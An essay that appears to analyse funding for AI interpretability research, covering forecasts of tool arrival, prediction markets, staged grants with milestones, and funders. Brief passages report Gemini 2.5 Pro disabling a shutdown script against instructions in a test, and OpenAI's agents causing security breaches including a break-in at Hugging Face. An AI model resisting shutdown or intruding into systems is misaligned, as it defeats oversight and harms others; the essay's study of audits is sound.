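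AI could plausibly speed up interpretability research, because much of the work consists of experiments that run entirely on computers, such as labelling neurons, changing activations and checking predictions. AI agents already do some of this. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for going further and training specialised AI assistants to explain other models better than people can. It says this approach offers grounded measures of progress, which would also help with one of the field's weakest areas. If such assistants made interpretability four times as fast while the rest of AI research became twice as fast, the tool's chance of meeting the 2-year deadline would rise from 21% to 35%.

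There is stronger evidence, though, that automation is speeding up AI research in general. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A forecaster would want the same figure for interpretability tasks before assuming that the field will keep up.

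A shortage of human attention may also limit interpretability. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This is a particular problem for interpretability because an explanation that nobody has time to check gives people little reason to trust a model.

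The work that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up a project. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their usual speed, the whole project takes 28% as long as before, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Some delays don't shrink at all, such as a test's six-month wait for problems to appear after a model's release.

An AI assistant that interprets a model for people would get around the reading problem, but people would still have to judge whether the assistant was right. Tools that describe activations in plain language already produce descriptions with invented details. Researchers could plant problems in a model and measure how often the assistant gets these known cases wrong, but an assistant built from the model under study might share that model's blind spots.

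Companies' impressions of how far automation has gone are a poor guide to the deadline. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR judged that a survey of model use cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Completion rates on defined tasks, like OpenAI's, are better evidence, although they leave out the work of choosing which tasks to do.

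The shared cause also affects how much a forecaster should react to news about automated research. For example, automated research might be equally likely to succeed or stall, with the AI's median at 2 years if it succeeds and 5 if it stalls. If the tool's median is 7.5 years in both cases, the tool's chance of coming first is 21% if automation succeeds and 40% if it stalls, an average of about 31%. If automation also affects the tool, giving it a median of 5 years if automation succeeds and 10 if it stalls, the chances become 29% and 33%, and the average is still about 31%. News that automation is working should then lower the forecast by only 2 points, compared with 9 if automation affected only the AI.

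The 2026 evidence does not yet justify assuming that interpretability will gain more than the rest of AI research. A forecaster could reasonably leave the ratio of the medians unchanged until someone publishes completion rates for both kinds of work.

### How accurate forecasts are beyond five years

Researchers often score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous hard math problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. An 81% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.66 if it doesn't, while a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it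 doesn't. One question is far too few to show who forecasts well.

The best direct evidence on long-range probabilities comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that national borders would change. By 2022 all the forecast periods had ended.

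Specialists on nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). Specialists on borders had no advantage, scoring 0.097 compared with 0.092 for others. Error grew with how far ahead the forecast was in both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders. Between a 5-year and a 25-year forecast, the fitted trend adds about 0.04 to the Brier score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders.

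Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless, but the study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose events that are rare and slow to develop. A country's weapons programme is often visible years before its first test, whereas a new idea in interpretability could overturn the field within months. The result gives little reason to trust a specialist's 10-year forecast about interpretability, unless the field develops something equally visible, such as a steady rise in detection rates across comparable audits.

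Shorter forecasts also leave room for error. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years out. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that the decline was smaller than people citing this result often suggest. He also explained that a funder might do worse than Tetlock's forecasters, because grant investigators often write their questions quickly and imprecisely and rarely have clear base rates. In their favour, many of his colleagues knew to start from a base rate where one existed, and many had practised judging their own confidence.

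People also tend to misjudge how chances add up over time. With a constant annual chance *f*, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Someone who gives the tool an 8.8% chance each year should give it 37% over five years and 60% over ten. If a researcher gives it 10% for next year and 15% for the next decade, a funder should ask why progress would slow so sharply after the first year.

### Public forecasts about interpretability

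*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the most relevant survey result. In 2023, only 20% of 912 respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of typical leading AI systems. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10% to 40% chance. For whether at least some systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, the median answer was an even chance.

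These answers are about AI systems explaining themselves to users, which is different from auditors finding hidden problems. Auditors could catch most of a model's defects even if it gave users poor explanations. Still, a large group of researchers, most with no particular stake in interpretability, was doubtful about 2028 and only moderately hopeful about 2043.

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, is much more optimistic. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he predicts that people will have fully decoded neural networks by 2028. This is an ambitious forecast from someone whose company sells interpretability, so it is more useful for checking Ho's record later than for setting a probability now.

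Existing prediction markets on interpretability are awkwardly worded, which limits their use for this estimate. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency* stood at 26% in May 2026. It resolves yes if anyone finds a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, decides the result by personal judgment. A tool could detect deception very well using familiar concepts without meeting this condition, so the 26% is weak evidence about safety.

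Manifold's market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, about a small language model from 2019, stood at 33% in April 2026. A commenter pointed out that the market pays out only when researchers agree that the problem is completely solved, and otherwise stays open indefinitely. A trader who thinks this will never happen could wait forever for a payout, so the price measures neither the share of the work done, as the title suggests, nor the probability of a solution by a given date.

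A third market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), has already closed. It used a list of research questions that Neel Nanda published in December 2022. Despite its title, the market counted problems that people had worked on, whether or not they solved them, and it depended on people keeping the list up to date. In July 2023 the list showed existing work on 12 of the 200 problems, or 6%, and the market later settled at 14%.

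### Separate estimates for separate payoffs

The table uses the exponential race to give separate estimates for three payoffs, because a single probability that interpretability "works" would leave out most of what a funder needs to know. The chances of eventual success and the medians are judgments, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own and recalculate.

| Payoff | Chance it ever arrives | Median wait if it does | Chance in time, AI median 2 years | Chance in time, AI median 5 years |
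|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful audits: internal evidence changes a decision to release, retrain or restrict a model, and an outsider can confirm it | 90% | 1 year | 60% | 75% |
| Reliable detection of most problems in a leading model | 15% | 7.5 years | 3% | 6% |
| Near-complete understanding of a leading model | 4% | 15 years | 0.5% | 1% |

The estimate for useful audits is high because Anthropic already uses internal evidence in its assessments, and one confirmed case of a tool changing a decision would be enough. The 1-year median is the midpoint of the 6 to 18 months in Lindsey's update. The main doubt is whether an outsider could confirm that the developer would have decided differently without the tool.

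The 15% estimate for reliable detection lies between the 12% and 17% from the signals and includes no increase for automated research. Modeling the wait as three discoveries in sequence, rather than as exponential, would lower the chance of meeting the 2-year deadline from 3% to 2%. The figures for near-complete understanding are the least certain, because no past case resembles it closely.

The payoffs overlap, so a funder should not add their probabilities together. A team that understood a model almost completely could probably also detect most of its problems. It would also help to decide in advance whether work done by AI counts. The sensible rule is to count it if people had the resulting tool, and good reason to trust it, before the dangerous AI arrived. An explanation that the dangerous AI itself produced afterwards would not count, even if it were complete.

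Useful audits are about 19 times as likely as reliable detection to arrive within the 2-year deadline. Reliable detection would still be the more valuable aim if it cost the same to pursue and prevented more than 19 times as much harm.

A tool could also arrive in time but fail on the AI that matters. An audit method that changes a decision in 2027 might not work on a model released in 2029. But a late tool may still be useful if the first dangerous system does limited damage and developers go on to build others.

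## Funding the work in stages and deciding when to stop

A 6% chance that reliable detection arrives in time can be worth paying for if success would prevent enough harm. But other people already fund the work, so a new grant accounts for only part of that 6%, and the funder needs to estimate how much the grant would raise the chance.

Suppose a $10 million grant would raise the chance of success from 6% to 6.5%, and success would prevent $10 billion of harm. The grant is worth half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million, which is five times its cost. It is still the wrong choice if spending the same money on security against model theft would prevent $80 million of harm. These figures are invented, but a funder has to make a comparison like this because almost any serious safety project looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing.

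Researchers are scarce too. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability. In a field that small, a new grant may just draw people away from other safety work. The grant would then add only the difference between what they achieve in the new job and what they would have achieved in the old one.

### What a cheap first stage is worth

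A funder who doubts a project can pay for a small test before deciding on the rest. Suppose a team wants $10 million to develop a tool. If the approach is sound, the tool will do as much good as $40 million spent on the funder's next-best option, and otherwise it will do none. The funder gives the approach a 20% chance of being sound, so the expected benefit is $8 million, too little to justify funding the whole project now.

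For $1 million, however, the team could build a rough version for outsiders to test. Sound approaches pass the test 80% of the time, and unsound ones 20%.

1. The chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Half of that comes from sound approaches, so a pass raises the chance that the approach is sound from 20% to 50%.
2. After a pass, spending $10 million brings an expected benefit of $20 million, a net gain of $10 million.
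3. After a failure, the chance that the approach is sound falls to about 6%, and the funder stops.
4. Before the test, the option to continue is therefore worth 32% of $10 million, or $3.2 million. After paying for the test, the funder is $2.2 million ahead on average.

The test is worth funding if it costs less than $3.2 million. It will usually end in a decision to stop, and a funder who sees that as $1 million wasted will probably not run many more tests.

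A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The same test has very different values for funders who start with different estimates:

| Chance that the approach is sound | After a pass | After a failure | What the funder does | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% | Stops either way | Nothing |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | Continues only after a pass | $3.2 million |
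| 50% | 80% | 20% | Continues only after a pass | $1 million |
| 60% | 86% | 27% | Continues either way | Nothing |

The value of success also matters. If it were $400 million instead of $40 million, a funder who started at 5% would pay for the whole project even without a test. Having a test would still gain them $3.7 million, because they could stop if it failed.

Testing also takes time, and dangerous AI may arrive before the test is finished. If the median time until that AI arrives is two years, there is a 29% chance that it arrives during a year-long test, which lowers the value of the option from $3.2 million to about $2.3 million. A six-month test lowers the value by about half that amount. The funder can also keep the team employed while outsiders run the test, so that the second stage can start as soon as the test ends.

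### Milestones and a stopping rule

By the time results arrive, the funder and the team will both have reasons to continue. They should therefore agree on the rules before any money changes hands:

1. Fix the milestones and baselines. A team that chooses its comparison afterwards can usually find one that it wins.
2. Pay outsiders to test the tool, perhaps with 10% of the budget. The testers should keep the planted problems secret and change them between rounds, so that the team cannot build a tool that finds only those problems.
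3. Record forecasts. The team, the funder and at least one sceptic should each write down the chance of reaching every milestone, with the grant and without it.
4. Ask the people who built the tool, as well as its other sponsors, what has gone wrong so far.
5. Write down which results would end support and which would redirect it. Someone who did not argue for the grant should make the decision.

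The baseline should include very simple methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning rather than studying its internals. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and shut down. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so a tool built to explain the behaviour from the model's activations would have had nothing to add.

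These sample milestones are for an $11 million grant to build a tool that uses a model's internal activity to find hidden problems. The first stage costs $1 million and ends at month 6.

| By | Milestone | If the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | The team, testers and funder agree on the baselines, the cost limit for each audit and the pass mark, and record their forecasts | Release no more money until they do |
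| Month 6 | Testers run 100 audits with the tool and 100 with the best black-box methods, at equal cost, and the tool finds the planted problem at least 14 percentage points more often | End support for the tool and publish the result |
| Month 15 | The tool passes the same test on a model released after the grant began, with at most a month of adaptation | Redirect the money to making the tool work on new models |
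| Month 20 | At least half of the tool's warnings are correct in a test where most models have no planted problem | Use the tool only to choose cases for closer study |
| Month 30 | An outsider confirms that the tool's evidence changed a decision to release, retrain or restrict a model | End support, with six months' pay while the researchers find other work |

The pass mark at month 6 makes passing by luck unlikely. If the audits are independent, a tool that makes no difference has about a 3% chance of passing, and one that raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% has a more than 80% chance. In the earlier example, 20% of unsound approaches pass because a tool can find planted problems and still miss the ones that arise naturally.

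A missed milestone is good evidence against a tool only if someone could test the tool. If a developer refuses access to its model, the team may miss the month-30 milestone even though its tool is good, just as the 1976 fusion plan missed dates that depended on funding it never received. One extension would be fair in that case. A second refusal should count against the grant, because a tool that no developer will use cannot prevent harm. Google DeepMind's team applies a similar limit to its own exploratory work. It aims to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and advises researchers who have not found a way to test their idea to extend the deadline only once.

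A funder should also end some grants that are going well. If a cheaper black-box method starts to catch the same problems as the interpretability tool, the funder has less reason to keep paying for the tool, even if the team has met every milestone.

### Who pays for the work now

Many published figures cover alignment research in general, so they give only a rough idea of how much funding interpretability receives. If we assume that each of the 30 to 60 people in pragmatic interpretability costs $500,000 a year, including computing, that work costs $15 million to $30 million a year.

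The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for independent research. The fund has since grown to £27 million, and the institute has announced the first 60 grantees. Anthropic is among the backers, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are best pursued outside the leading labs.

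One grant in 2026 was more than four times as large as that fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June to work on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet."

The grant is staged, though not in the way the example above recommends. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on "hiring success and compute needs". These conditions make sure that Resolution can use the money, but they don't depend on what its research finds, so it could meet them while making little progress. Resolution does list evidence of why alignment is hard among the results it hopes to produce. Funders should encourage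 this, because a team that can report bad news without embarrassment is easier to stop or redirect.

Companies may be willing to spend far more. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. If developers will pay for tools that find the causes of such incidents, a charity can probably do more good by funding work they neglect, such as independent tests of those tools.

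Government money could also fill gaps. The Federation of American Scientists memo has three proposals:

- Congress should fund interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody makes one that meets a set standard.
- Federal agencies should work with AI companies and interpretability groups to attack AI systems meant for high-stakes uses, then try to fix the weaknesses they find.
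- Agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

An advance market commitment has a built-in stopping rule, since the government pays nothing until a product meets a standard. But standard measures of interpretability may be premature, according to the memo. The purchasing rule has the same problem, because agencies may reward companies for persuasive explanations until they can tell which ones are correct. The joint security work looks most useful now, because it starts from known weaknesses.

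### How grantmakers choose

Money may soon be less scarce than people who can judge how to spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and very few advisers able to vet proposals. The shortage is plausible, although a recruiter has reason to make the job sound important. If the shortage is real, simple written tests become more valuable, because they take less of an expert's time than judging each project afresh.

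One critic, who spent five years running competitions for US homelessness grants, thinks AI safety grantmakers rely too much on informal judgment. In those competitions, independent panels scored applications against published criteria. At five large AI safety funders, the critic found no formal scoring of most AI governance grants and no staff with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The critic also argued that grantmakers favour research because most of them come from research, and estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

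The critic had built up an advocacy group and wanted more money for such work, so this is not a neutral account. The staff survey also relied on online profiles, which may be incomplete. Still, the critic sensibly recommends assigning points to written criteria and letting grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why. This should work better for interpretability than for governance, because testers can at least count how many planted problems a tool finds, while it is very hard to tell whether a policy paper reduced the risk of catastrophe.

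In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, tried a different way of guiding donations. It forecast the success of 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July, each at three levels of funding. For most, success meant that outsiders would publicly use or act on the project's new work by the end of 2028. Comparing a proposal's three forecasts gives an estimate of what a donation itself would change.

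For Transluce, the research lab that built circuits from neurons, the forecast chance of success was 21% with no donation, 25% with $500,000 and 31% with $1.96 million. The first $500,000 added 4 points, or 8 per million dollars, and the rest added 6, or about 4 per million. Timaeus, another research group, had a 46% chance without a donation, which $589,000 would raise only to 49%. Timaeus had already merged into Resolution, so a small extra donation would change little. A donor who looked only at the chance of success would have preferred Timaeus, even though the money would probably have made less difference there.

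The experiment is a promising start, but the numbers are rough. A 3-point difference from an automated forecaster may be noise, and nobody can observe what would have happened at the other two funding levels. FutureSearch also made the forecasts without contacting the applicants, so it didn't have what they knew about failed experiments.

The choice of outcome matters too. FutureSearch notes that many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately but seldom name outside toolmakers in official documents. The 21% forecast therefore depends partly on how companies write their reports. A funder could avoid this problem by accepting confidential evidence of use, as long as an outsider has checked it.

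### Should the money go elsewhere?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that funders should scale the work down and plan as though it will fail. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists study large patterns instead of tracing every molecule, and explaining a model neuron by neuron may be as hopeless as tracing the molecules would be. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly all of that information. The omissions will include rare cases, which are often where the danger lies.

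Critics of interpretability research also point to its poor record. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that some of them barely changed when layers of the network were replaced with random values, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but a slight change in the task's format made the explanation less accurate.

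The argument about size is much stronger against some uses of interpretability than others. No engineer can remember every line of a large program, but engineers still find bugs because they can look up the part they need. Similarly, a developer who wants to know why a model attacked a real computer does not need an explanation of everything else the model can do. But the objection is hard to answer when somebody wants to certify that a model will never deceive people, because they have to worry about the rare cases.

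Cammarata answers the argument from past failures with the example of the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. That layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and weak research tools. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If this is right, some early disappointments came more from the networks and tools of the time than from complexity itself. But the evidence covers only neurons in an image model, and labeling each neuron falls far short of predicting what a language model will do in a rare case.

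In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in it. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in much the same way, and both count as pragmatic interpretability. A funder who accepts the article's whole argument should therefore move money from full reverse-engineering to steering and similar methods, but does not have to leave the field.

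### Should researchers have to explain how their work will pay off?

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who answered Google DeepMind's team with the argument about Newton and Darwin, has nearly the opposite worry. He objects to asking researchers to explain how their work will lead to the desired benefit (a "theory of change"), because major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity.

Ngo also thinks the AI safety field has become less ambitious. Many researchers now aim only for modest reductions in risk, and newcomers may never learn that others once hoped to understand intelligence at a fundamental level. Ngo considered the DeepMind team's approach more principled than most of the work this criticism was aimed at.

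Another participant replied that curiosity had also driven progress in AI, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning advanced by dropping this aim and pursuing scores that were easier to measure. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make such a story fit the facts afterwards.

The larger problem with the argument is that people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. Even Newton's curiosity led him to spend years on alchemy. To know whether open-ended research is a good bet, a funder would also need to count the people whose curiosity led nowhere, and there is no such count for interpretability.

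In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues agree with Ngo that basic science may produce rarer but larger successes and that part of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how large that part should be. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many people even without special encouragement, because researchers enjoy it.

The five-person Anthropic group behind the Sonnet 4.5 work would take an interesting question and try many things until they understood what was happening. Lindsey, who led the group, found measurable tasks helpful as a final check but not as a guide along the way. A funder can make the same compromise by letting researchers choose their own questions and asking them to show at the end that their answer predicts or changes something.

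### A portfolio with room for open-ended work

A funder with $20 million might put $12 million into staged grants like the one in the table, $4 million into independent testing and $4 million into open-ended research. This split is a judgment. A funder who expects dangerous AI within two years should probably put less into open-ended research, perhaps 10%, because few new discoveries would become usable tools in that time.

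Open-ended funding needs different rules. The funder could choose researchers by the quality of their past work and support them for three years without asking for a theory of change. Each researcher would publish at least one prediction about a model every year that outsiders could test. A wrong prediction would not end the grant, but three years without a testable one would be a good reason not to renew it. Fixing the open-ended share of the budget in advance also protects it, because some urgent incident will always seem to deserve the money more.

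The case for outside funding of long-term interpretability research is stronger now that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have shifted away from it. Their decisions are some evidence that the work is unlikely to succeed, but they also make an outside grant less likely to pay for something a company would have done anyway. The next dollar could therefore do more good than it would have in 2024.

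### The funder's own influence

A large funder that withdraws can make a pessimistic forecast come true. Resolution is especially vulnerable because Coefficient Giving is its only funder at first, though Resolution plans to raise money from others later.

When a large funder leaves the field, others may follow without knowing why it left. A funder that stops should publish the test, the result and the forecasts, so that others can tell whether the tool failed or the funder's priorities changed. Several months' notice also helps, because a team that suddenly loses its funding may break up before anyone else can look at the evidence.

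Generous funding can also do harm by rewarding inflated promises. Staged grants limit this, because a modest applicant and a boastful one receive the same $1 million for the first test. But a boastful applicant can still exaggerate the value of the second stage, so the funder should make its own estimate of the benefit of success.

Keeping a record of each applicant's Brier scores also helps, because applicants have less reason to exaggerate if past scores affect future grants. The funder should choose the milestones, though, or applicants will learn to promise only what they are sure to achieve.

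The source of the money can create a subtler bias. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

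This does not make Redwood's findings wrong. But if a fall in AI shares cut donations, safety groups could lose money just when companies were under pressure to spend less on safety. A funder can reduce the risk by setting aside money for outside testing at the start of a grant and choosing testers who do not depend on donors with a large stake in the company whose model they test.
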